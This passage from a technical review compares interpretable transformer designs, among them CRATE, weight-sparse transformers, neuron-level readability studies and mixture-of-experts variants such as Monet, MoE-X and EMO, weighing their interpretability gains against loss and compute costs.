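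The loss gap between CRATE and GPT-2 grew from 0.23 nats at one layer to 0.32 at two and 0.35 at three, where CRATE's perplexity was about 42% higher. For the two larger sizes, Bai and Ma describe CRATE's losses as close to GPT-2's but acknowledge that it performs worse. The 12-layer CRATE learned more slowly, and its loss was still falling when GPT-2's had nearly leveled off.

Comparing models with the same number of layers is unfair because a CRATE layer has about half as many weights as an ordinary transformer layer. Two-layer CRATE has the same number of parameters as one-layer GPT-2, and its loss is 0.28 nats lower. But three-layer CRATE's loss is 0.23 nats higher than that of two-layer GPT-2, which has only 1% more parameters. Having fewer weights also doesn't mean a CRATE layer uses less compute, since the published code multiplies by the dictionary five times per layer, while an ordinary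 MLP does two multiplications of that size.

The reported interpretability gain of "up to 103%" comes from the random score at six layers, where CRATE scored 6.4 and GPT-2 scored 3.1. These scores correspond to correlations below 0.07, so explanations predicted very little about either model's neurons on random text. GPT-2 did better on all three tests at one layer, and CRATE's lead on two of them was small at 12 layers. As with SoLU, the benefit was smaller in the largest model than in most of the smaller ones.

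Applying sparse autoencoders after training narrowed the difference further on the short test. Autoencoder features averaged about 17 for both CRATE and the three smallest GPT-2 models, well above CRATE's own neurons. By this measure, someone who planned to use an autoencoder anyway would have gained almost nothing from CRATE. The longer tests were less favorable to autoencoders, and CRATE's neurons scored higher there than GPT-2's autoencoder features.

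### Scaling CRATE for images

CRATE had already scaled poorly on images. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) noted in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* that the original Base model reached 70.8% on ImageNet, against 84.0% for an ordinary vision transformer, and that moving to the Large size added only 0.5 points. They blamed the sparse-coding step, whose dictionary had an eighth as many weights as an ordinary MLP.

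They tested three changes on a Base model that started at 68.5%. A wider dictionary added 5.3 points, a separate dictionary for rebuilding the output added 2.0, and a residual connection, which lets information skip the step, brought the total gain to about 8. With smaller image patches, the improved Base model reached 83.2% and the Large model 85.1%. A Huge model trained on images paired with text reached 72.3% without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points above the Large model on the same test.

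The redesign clearly fixed CRATE's failure to improve with size. It is less clear whether CRATE matched the baseline, because the 83.2% CRATE model used 8-pixel patches and the 84.0% baseline used 16-pixel ones, so CRATE had four times as many patches to process per image.

Some of the accuracy again came from a looser constraint. With a separate output dictionary, the layer no longer rebuilds a token from the entries it matched, and the residual connection lets information bypass the sparse code. Yang and colleagues maintain that the design remains mathematically interpretable, and they found that larger models' features separated objects in images increasingly well without training for that task. Most of the gain came from the wider dictionary, which loosens the constraint least. The CRATE language model already had the wider dictionary but neither of the other two changes, so it is the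 stricter test, and it performed worse than its baseline.

### Readable neurons in ordinary models

SoLU and CRATE address a problem that may be smaller than their designers thought. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in ordinary networks are understandable. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

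Cammarata also disputes that superposition caused the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1, an early image network that was a standard example of the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. After architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. If engineering for performance generally improves readability too, as it did here, a trade-off between the two is not inevitable, and SoLU's performance penalty without normalization may have been partly an optimization problem, as Elhage and colleagues first thought.

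Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study done for Anthropic's fellowship program. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

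In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that ordinary neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Arora and colleagues used ordinary neurons to trace circuits, the chains of neurons behind a particular output, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

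It is less clear how much of a model the readable activity covers. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each token to a few small MLPs called experts. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage when the alternative was random text. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%, which is almost 0.06 nats if the loss is about 2 nats. A dense model with a reducible loss of 0.5 nats would need about twice the training compute to make up that difference. The weak activations, where SoLU's hidden features also seem to be, therefore still matter for performance.

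*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, but the number rose. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. It is unknown whether these findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished architectures, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) pointed out.

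These findings weaken the case for constraints whose only benefit is clearer individual neurons. SoLU's raters applied the same test to both models, so its advantage in quick inspection was probably real, but an ordinary model examined with 2026 tools may leave little room for improvement. A fair comparison would apply those tools to SoLU, CRATE and ordinary models of the same size. SoLU with normalization reduces performance so little that even a small advantage in readability might justify it, but a performance gap as large as CRATE's would require a much larger advantage. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, someone tracing one prediction in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have hundreds of thousands of active neurons to connect. Constraints that reduce the number of connections could make this tracing easier.

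## Transformers with most weights set to zero

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others. Weight-sparse transformers remove most of these connections during training. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (L. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small ones trained on Python code. It estimates that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary dense model of comparable capability.

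### How the training works

The architecture is close to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most of the models have eight layers and represent each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimizer updates every weight, as in ordinary training.
2. The software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

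A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next update also applies to it and may make it large enough to keep. Training starts with a dense network, and the number of weights allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This gradual reduction, known as annealing, helped training substantially. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training.

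The constraint on activations is milder than the one on weights. At each point in a layer, the network keeps the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity made the models easier to interpret for a given loss, but too much worsened the trade-off between interpretability and loss.

One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, stays dense. It adjusts the prediction according to how often the second token follows the first, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize those frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in some of the models. It bypasses the sparse weights, but this is fairly harmless because each entry concerns only two tokens and people can read it directly.

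### Measuring interpretability by circuit size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in Python code. In one, the model has to keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=" after its name. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers that represent a token. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node, balancing performance on the task against the number of nodes left on. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a typical probability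 of about 86% for the correct token. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks, and lower is better.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on Python code and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, although the dense model took much less compute to train. When they removed a circuit from a sparse model and left everything else in place, performance on the circuit's task collapsed.

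### The circuit that closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One sparse model does this as follows:

1. The opening token is a parenthesis followed by a single or double quote. Two neurons in the first MLP detect the two kinds of quote.
2. The neurons write to two channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
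3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first channel to find the opening quote, then copies the value of the second channel to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the probability of a closing single quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so even someone who didn't know the task would have few connections to check. Gao and colleagues also examined how the node that holds the copied value behaves on ordinary Python code. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a favorable example and say that others are less clean.

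Another circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average passes a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes when an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, or when a very long list dilutes it. Both caused mistakes in the full model, and the long list also caused them in dense models of similar capability. These results are stronger evidence than a circuit diagram alone because the explanation correctly predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for.

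The bracket circuit is harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. They picked three circuits that seemed simple, spent about a day of a researcher's time on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. The average circuit in the scaling experiments had from several hundred to a few thousand edges, so a circuit with nine edges is far from typical.

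### Wider models improve, but at a high cost

In their scaling experiments, Gao and colleagues used budgets of 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, with up to roughly a billion weights in total, including zeros. With the total fixed, allowing more nonzero weights lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. They call the best available combinations of loss and circuit size the capability-interpretability frontier.

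Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved this frontier, giving both lower loss and smaller circuits. In a wider model, the same number of connections can be placed in more possible positions during training, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them.

This result compares sparse models only with other sparse models, so it isn't evidence that the performance penalty disappears with scale. The extra width also takes a lot of compute, because the training code multiplies by the zeros too. Training a model with a billion weights takes about as much compute as training a dense model of that size, even if only a million of the weights are nonzero. The estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute comes from comparing them with dense models, and it applies to both training and running them.

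This compute multiplier is far larger than the 1.09 or 1.30 that a gap of 0.02 nats would imply. If the exponent of 0.15 for ordinary language models also held here, the sparse model would have twice the dense model's reducible loss at equal compute for a multiplier of 100, and 2.8 times for a multiplier of 1,000. Gao and colleagues give a range but no curve, so their results don't show whether the multiplier rises or falls as models grow.

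Two other findings by Gao and colleagues are discouraging for larger models. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, and developers of ordinary models expect to increase text and model size together. Gao and colleagues also say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights, about 12,000 times the largest number of nonzero weights they allowed.

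### Why better hardware may not close the gap

Modern AI chips are fast mainly because they multiply matrices in large blocks. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which do this multiplication, and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Tensor cores need numbers in regular, contiguous blocks. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either load and multiply the zeros around them or use the general-purpose units, which can skip zeros. Gao and colleagues found the general-purpose units worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. NVIDIA chips also support a regular pattern in which at least two of every four weights are zero, but this can at most double the speed, and the gain was usually smaller in Gao and colleagues' tests.

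Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Finding the largest weights after an update requires computing the update for every weight, including those now at zero. The optimizer also keeps running averages for every weight, and training got worse when Gao and colleagues discarded most of these averages. Annealing further limits the speedup, because the network is far from sparse for much of the run.

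A chip designed for sparse networks would help, but it would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it impossible for this kind of sparsity to match the hardware efficiency of dense networks.

How efficiently a chip can do the arithmetic explains only part of the 100- to 1,000-fold difference. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement in the rest. For example, many neurons stop being active during training, and the method probably doesn't search well for the best set of connections. They are also interested in combining weight sparsity with mixture-of-experts designs. Even so, they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and they call training an interpretable frontier model this way infeasible.

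*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), a project of Sakana AI and NVIDIA, gives an idea of how much of the theoretical saving from sparsity is achieved on real chips. It reports setting over 99% of MLP activations, rather than weights, to zero with a negligible effect on test performance. Specially written GPU code then made models with billions of parameters up to 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% faster to train, which is useful but far less than the 99% figure might suggest. Because the weights stay dense, the method doesn't give each neuron fewer connections to trace.

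### Uses that don't require a sparse frontier model

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to replace frontier models, so they suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They built bridges, which translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. Before every attention step and every MLP, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. Training penalizes translation errors. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

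A person can then change a readable node in the sparse model and carry the change across the bridge to the dense model. In a test with four-layer models, Gao and colleagues used a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type node as if the string were single-quoted. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a node that helps determine whether a line should end in a colon had the expected effect, but it was weaker. Both examples were hand-picked, and the results are preliminary.

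Bridges avoid the loss of performance because people keep using the dense model. But they turn the sparse model into a post-hoc interpretability tool, and the accuracy of its explanations depends on how well the bridges translate between the two models. A sparse model that copied all of a frontier model's behavior would also be prohibitively expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. That could support a safety argument about one behavior without explaining the rest of the model.

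Another proposal is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. Largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models, which is some reason to expect shared patterns. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6PD rule. At the current multiplier of 100 to 1,000, a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, about 50 to 500 times the compute used for Chinchilla.

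In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao sets the nearer target of building an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. Researchers could then use what they learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao also acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency by extracting sparse circuits from dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

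### Whether the circuits show what the model does

A small circuit is useful only if the full model computes its answer in the same way. Jacob Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship program. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

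Drori then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task. The ordinary task was to predict "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule the model was unlikely to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The algorithm had partly created the behavior it was supposed to find by choosing what to remove.

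Another test used sentences with two people, in which the pronoun should match the first person named. All the sentences used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong. Some nodes also had different meanings before and after pruning.

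Normalization was part of the problem, as it was with SoLU. Pruning shrinks the activity that reaches the final layer, and normalization then scales it back up, so a few nodes can have an effect that originally took many. When Drori prevented this rescaling, the circuits became much larger.

Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their averages. Drori mostly set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages might have been more faithful. Drori also blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training itself. The bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the full model's errors, is therefore still convincing, but the 16-fold difference is less certain. Both models were pruned the same way, so some of the advantage is probably real, but nobody has shown how much would remain under a stricter test of faithfulness.

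### Reading individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters across all of the model's input, rather than on chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing those tokens to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. One successful function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

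To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function returned "true" and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

```
recovery = 1 - (L_f - L_0)/(L_off - L_0)
```

L_0 is the intact model's loss, L_off is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the function applies. A weight passed if recovery was at least 75% and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The function could apply to at most half of all tokens, which ruled out descriptions that were nearly always true. The table shows the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed on new text.

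| Model | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from OpenAI | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test widened the sparse models' relative advantage, which suggests that many of the dense models' passes were luck. The descriptions could also be quite specific. For example, one neuron in the Python model that seemed simply to detect numbers had nine input weights, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

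Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test. Some may have a clear purpose that the functions couldn't express, since these mostly depended on one token or its immediate neighbors. Even a description that passes the test is incomplete, because it predicts when a weight matters but not what the weight does.

The models being compared also differ in loss. Drori's two models share an architecture, but the dense one has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so each of its weights has a smaller effect that is harder to measure. Roughly a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. This doesn't undermine the result, because the constraint is meant to concentrate computation in fewer weights, but it leaves open how a dense model of the same capability would score.

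### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

Training became more efficient in 2026, though by much less than a factor of 100. Drori's training code runs about three times as fast as OpenAI's. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute than ordinary training, and interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

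Starting with an already trained dense model saves more. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. They choose A and B to reproduce the original layer's outputs on sample text as closely as possible for a fixed number of nonzero entries.

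One experiment replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had 26.77 million nonzero weights in those layers.

| Method | Training text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrices fitted to GPT-2 | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| The same, with nonzero values then fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
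| Sparse training from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned version reached the same loss with less than 1% of the text. That figure leaves out the text GPT-2 had already been trained on, but a developer who already has a dense model doesn't have to repeat that training. The fine-tuned version's circuits were about as small on two tasks. On two others, they passed a test that the circuits from sparse training failed, which checks whether removing a circuit harms performance.

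This method produces the same kind of sparse model with less compute, but the results don't show that the model performs as well as the original GPT-2. The sparsity was also mild, with about a third as many nonzero weights as in the original matrices. In OpenAI's sparsest models, where the extreme compute requirements arise, one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one matrix at a time in those models, so errors could not build up across layers.

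*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) comes closest to parity at a useful size, because its method constrains the model much less. It reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters kept their original loss after further training had cut attention to about 0.4% of its connections. The remaining connections link positions in the text, so they show which earlier tokens could have influenced a prediction. The weights are still dense, so anyone who wanted to know what the model did with those tokens would still have to untangle the connections inside each layer.

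## Models divided into experts or separate streams

Weight-sparse transformers are slow partly because their nonzero weights are scattered. A mixture of experts skips whole blocks of weights, which suits ordinary chips much better. It replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Developers use it for efficiency, but it also looks promising for interpretability because anyone with access to the model can record which experts processed each token.

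### How a mixture of experts works

A small component called a router chooses the experts for each token:

1. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's list of numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares.
2. The layer runs only the few experts with the largest shares.
3. It multiplies each expert's output by that expert's share and adds up the results.

Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which pushes the router to use all the experts about equally often.

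A model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are those it uses for a single token. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so a developer can add experts to give the model more capacity to store knowledge with little extra compute. The main drawback is memory use, because every expert has to be loaded even when it is idle.

The idea of dividing a model into experts is more than three decades old. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a 2017 translation model whose largest version had 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters but generalized worse than smaller versions. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compares a dense model with a mixture of experts trained on the same 130 billion tokens. Both had 1 billion active parameters, but the mixture had 14 billion in total. The mixture scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice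 test of academic subjects, and the dense model scored 33.0%.

### Why ordinary experts are hard to read

Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that an ordinary router had chosen for them. Most groups were grammatical categories, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, rather than subjects such as law or chemistry, so a single document used experts from all over the model. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores on that subject fell by about 10 points.

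Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that in three models a small group of experts, a "standing committee", received most of the routing whatever the subject. Smaller experts are only somewhat easier to interpret. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that about 15% of 8,192 small experts clearly belonged to a single category, based on manual inspection of the ten words each one promoted most.

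The neurons inside experts may be easier to interpret than the experts themselves. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a single neuron from an expert often detected a concept almost as well as many neurons together, while single neurons from dense models did much worse. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found subject-specific sets of neurons that cut across experts. Sets drawn from different samples of the same subject overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different subjects. Ordinary mixtures therefore have some specialization, but it doesn't closely follow the boundaries between experts.

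### Monet's 262,144 experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, suspected that experts cover unrelated topics because there are too few of them. Storing a huge number of separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each one from two parts. In the simpler of its two versions, every layer has 512 input parts and 512 output parts, and any input part can pair with any output part, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts:

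```
E_ij(x) = V_j * f(U_i * x + b_i) + c_j
```

Here U_i and b_i belong to input part i, V_j and c_j belong to output part j, and f is the activation function. The router scores the two parts separately and multiplies the scores. The number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts. A second version, which splits each expert into left and right halves, performed better.

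Monet doesn't save compute the way a mixture of experts usually does. Choosing among so many experts separately for each token would be impractical, so the software computes all the parts for every token and gives the unused ones a weight of zero. Monet therefore uses about as much compute as a dense model with the same total parameters, which is the baseline Park and colleagues chose. The comparison slightly favors Monet, which at the middle size had 9% more parameters than the dense model and used 8% more compute.

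Both designs were trained at three sizes on 100 billion tokens, with the dense LLaMA architecture as the baseline. The table shows average scores on eight question-answering tests for the better version of Monet, with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters, dense / Monet | No examples, dense / Monet | Five examples, dense / Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% / 45.3% | 49.2% / 48.5% |
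| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% / 47.8% | 51.8% / 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% / 51.1% | 56.7% / 55.0% |

Park and colleagues call Monet's performance competitive and cite its steady improvement with size as evidence that it scales. But the dense model improved with size too, and Monet did not catch up. As size increased, its deficit went from 1.0 to 0.9 points without examples in the prompt and from 0.7 to 1.7 points with them. Interpolating between the dense scores suggests that the largest Monet performs like a dense model with roughly 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters, about a third fewer than it has. This estimate is rough because it relies on one model at each size.

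The evidence for interpretability comes mainly from removing experts. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. By this rule, OLMoE, an ordinary mixture of experts, had no specialized experts. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 points, while the average for five other languages fell by only 1.1 points. In another test, the researchers removed the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with toxic output. The probability of toxic text after provocative prompts fell from 93% to 77%, with no change in average test scores.

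These results show that Monet's experts divide up knowledge in a way people can use. They are weaker evidence that each expert has one clear meaning. Park and colleagues give examples of experts with a single meaning, such as separate experts for "Bay" in "Bay Area" and in "Bayesian", but acknowledge that they have not tested the experts' descriptions quantitatively.

### MoE-X and sparse experts

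*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the neurons instead. It treats a mixture of experts as one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off, and its experiments suggested that width and sparsity both make neurons easier to interpret. The paper's design, MoE-X, has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token. It differs from an ordinary mixture of experts in two ways.

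Its experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons output exactly zero. In a chess model, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router also favors experts that will have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the count:

```
expected active neurons = D * Phi(m/s)
```

D is the number of neurons in the expert, and m and s are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs for the current token. Phi is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that an input is positive. The router estimates m and s from averages over the expert's weights, which takes little compute. Its scores closely tracked the true sparsity.

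Chess is a useful test because the true state of the board is known. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on written game records, all with the same number of active parameters. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, and "reconstruction" measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
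|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version on this test | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X matched the dense model's loss and had the most interpretable neurons, although the ordinary mixture of experts achieved nearly all of the gain in coverage. MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, so equal active parameters don't mean equal total training compute. Monet and SoLU did worse than the dense model on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's shared parts prevent its experts from working independently. The test scores individual neurons, but Park and colleagues make their claims about whole experts.

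Yang and colleagues tested the models on ordinary text by having a language model describe each neuron and then judge from the description alone which passages would activate it. The small MoE-X did about as well as GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and the medium MoE-X did better. Adding the autoencoder to GPT-2 Small raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60. MoE-X avoids this increase because its neurons are already part of the model.

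### How the choice of baseline changes the result

MoE-X's relative performance on text depends heavily on which model it is compared with. The small version has 180 million active parameters and about 520 million in total, an estimate based on GPT-2's dimensions. Its perplexity on a collection of web text was 19.42. Yang and colleagues trained all the models in the table below for the same number of steps, except the 180-million-parameter dense model, whose perplexity is interpolated from those of the two GPT-2 models.

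| Baseline | Active / total parameters | Perplexity | Loss of MoE-X relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million / 124 million | 22.83 | 0.16 nats lower |
| Dense model with equal active parameters | 180 million / 180 million | about 20.6 | 0.06 nats lower |
| Switch | 180 million / 520 million | 18.36 | 0.06 nats higher |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354 million / 354 million | 17.19 | 0.12 nats higher |

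The claim that MoE-X beats GPT-2 rests on the top row, where MoE-X has 45% more active parameters. Matching active parameters, which roughly matches compute, cuts the lead to 0.06 nats. If total parameters were matched instead, MoE-X would do worse than the dense model, since even GPT-2 Medium, with about a third fewer total parameters, is ahead by 0.12 nats. By the same interpolation, MoE-X matches a dense model of about 225 million parameters, so whether it leads, ties or trails depends on the size of the dense model it is compared with.

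Switch is the best baseline for measuring how much interpretability reduces MoE-X's performance, because it has the same active and total parameters and lacks only the changes made for interpretability. None of the dense baselines isolates this effect, because a mixture of experts normally beats a dense model with the same active parameters, which can hide any harm from the constraint. The small MoE-X has a loss 0.06 nats higher than Switch's. If the reducible loss is about 1.5 nats, making up that difference takes about 28% more compute.

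MoE-X did better against Switch at the medium size, where the models have 555 million active parameters. Its perplexity was lower on two of four text collections and higher on the other two. MoE-X's perplexity penalty may shrink with size, but one run at each of two sizes isn't enough to establish a trend.

The choice of baseline also matters at frontier scale. Developers build some of the largest models as mixtures of experts, so an interpretable design that only matches a dense model with the same number of active parameters would perform worse than the models they already build.

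### Experts grouped by topic

EMO, the design by Wang, Bhagia and Min, makes this stricter comparison at a larger size. It encourages experts to specialize by topic without anyone labeling the topics, on the assumption that the tokens in a document usually share one:

1. The router averages its shares for each expert over the whole document.
2. It keeps the experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. The size of the pool varies at random between documents.
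3. Each token chooses its eight experts from that pool.

Load balancing normally works against this, because it spreads the tokens of a few documents over all the experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore balanced expert use across many documents at once.

EMO and the ordinary mixture-of-experts model have the same architecture, with 128 experts per layer, 1 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total. They differ only in their training objective. The dense model also has 1 billion active parameters.

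| Model | Training tokens | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five text-generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary mixture | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary mixture | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

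Wang, Bhagia and Min's claim that EMO matches the ordinary mixture of experts is nearly right. EMO scored lower in four of the five columns at both training lengths, and its average deficit was 0.7 points after 130 billion tokens and 1.0 after 1 trillion. EMO would look like a large improvement if it were compared with the dense model instead.

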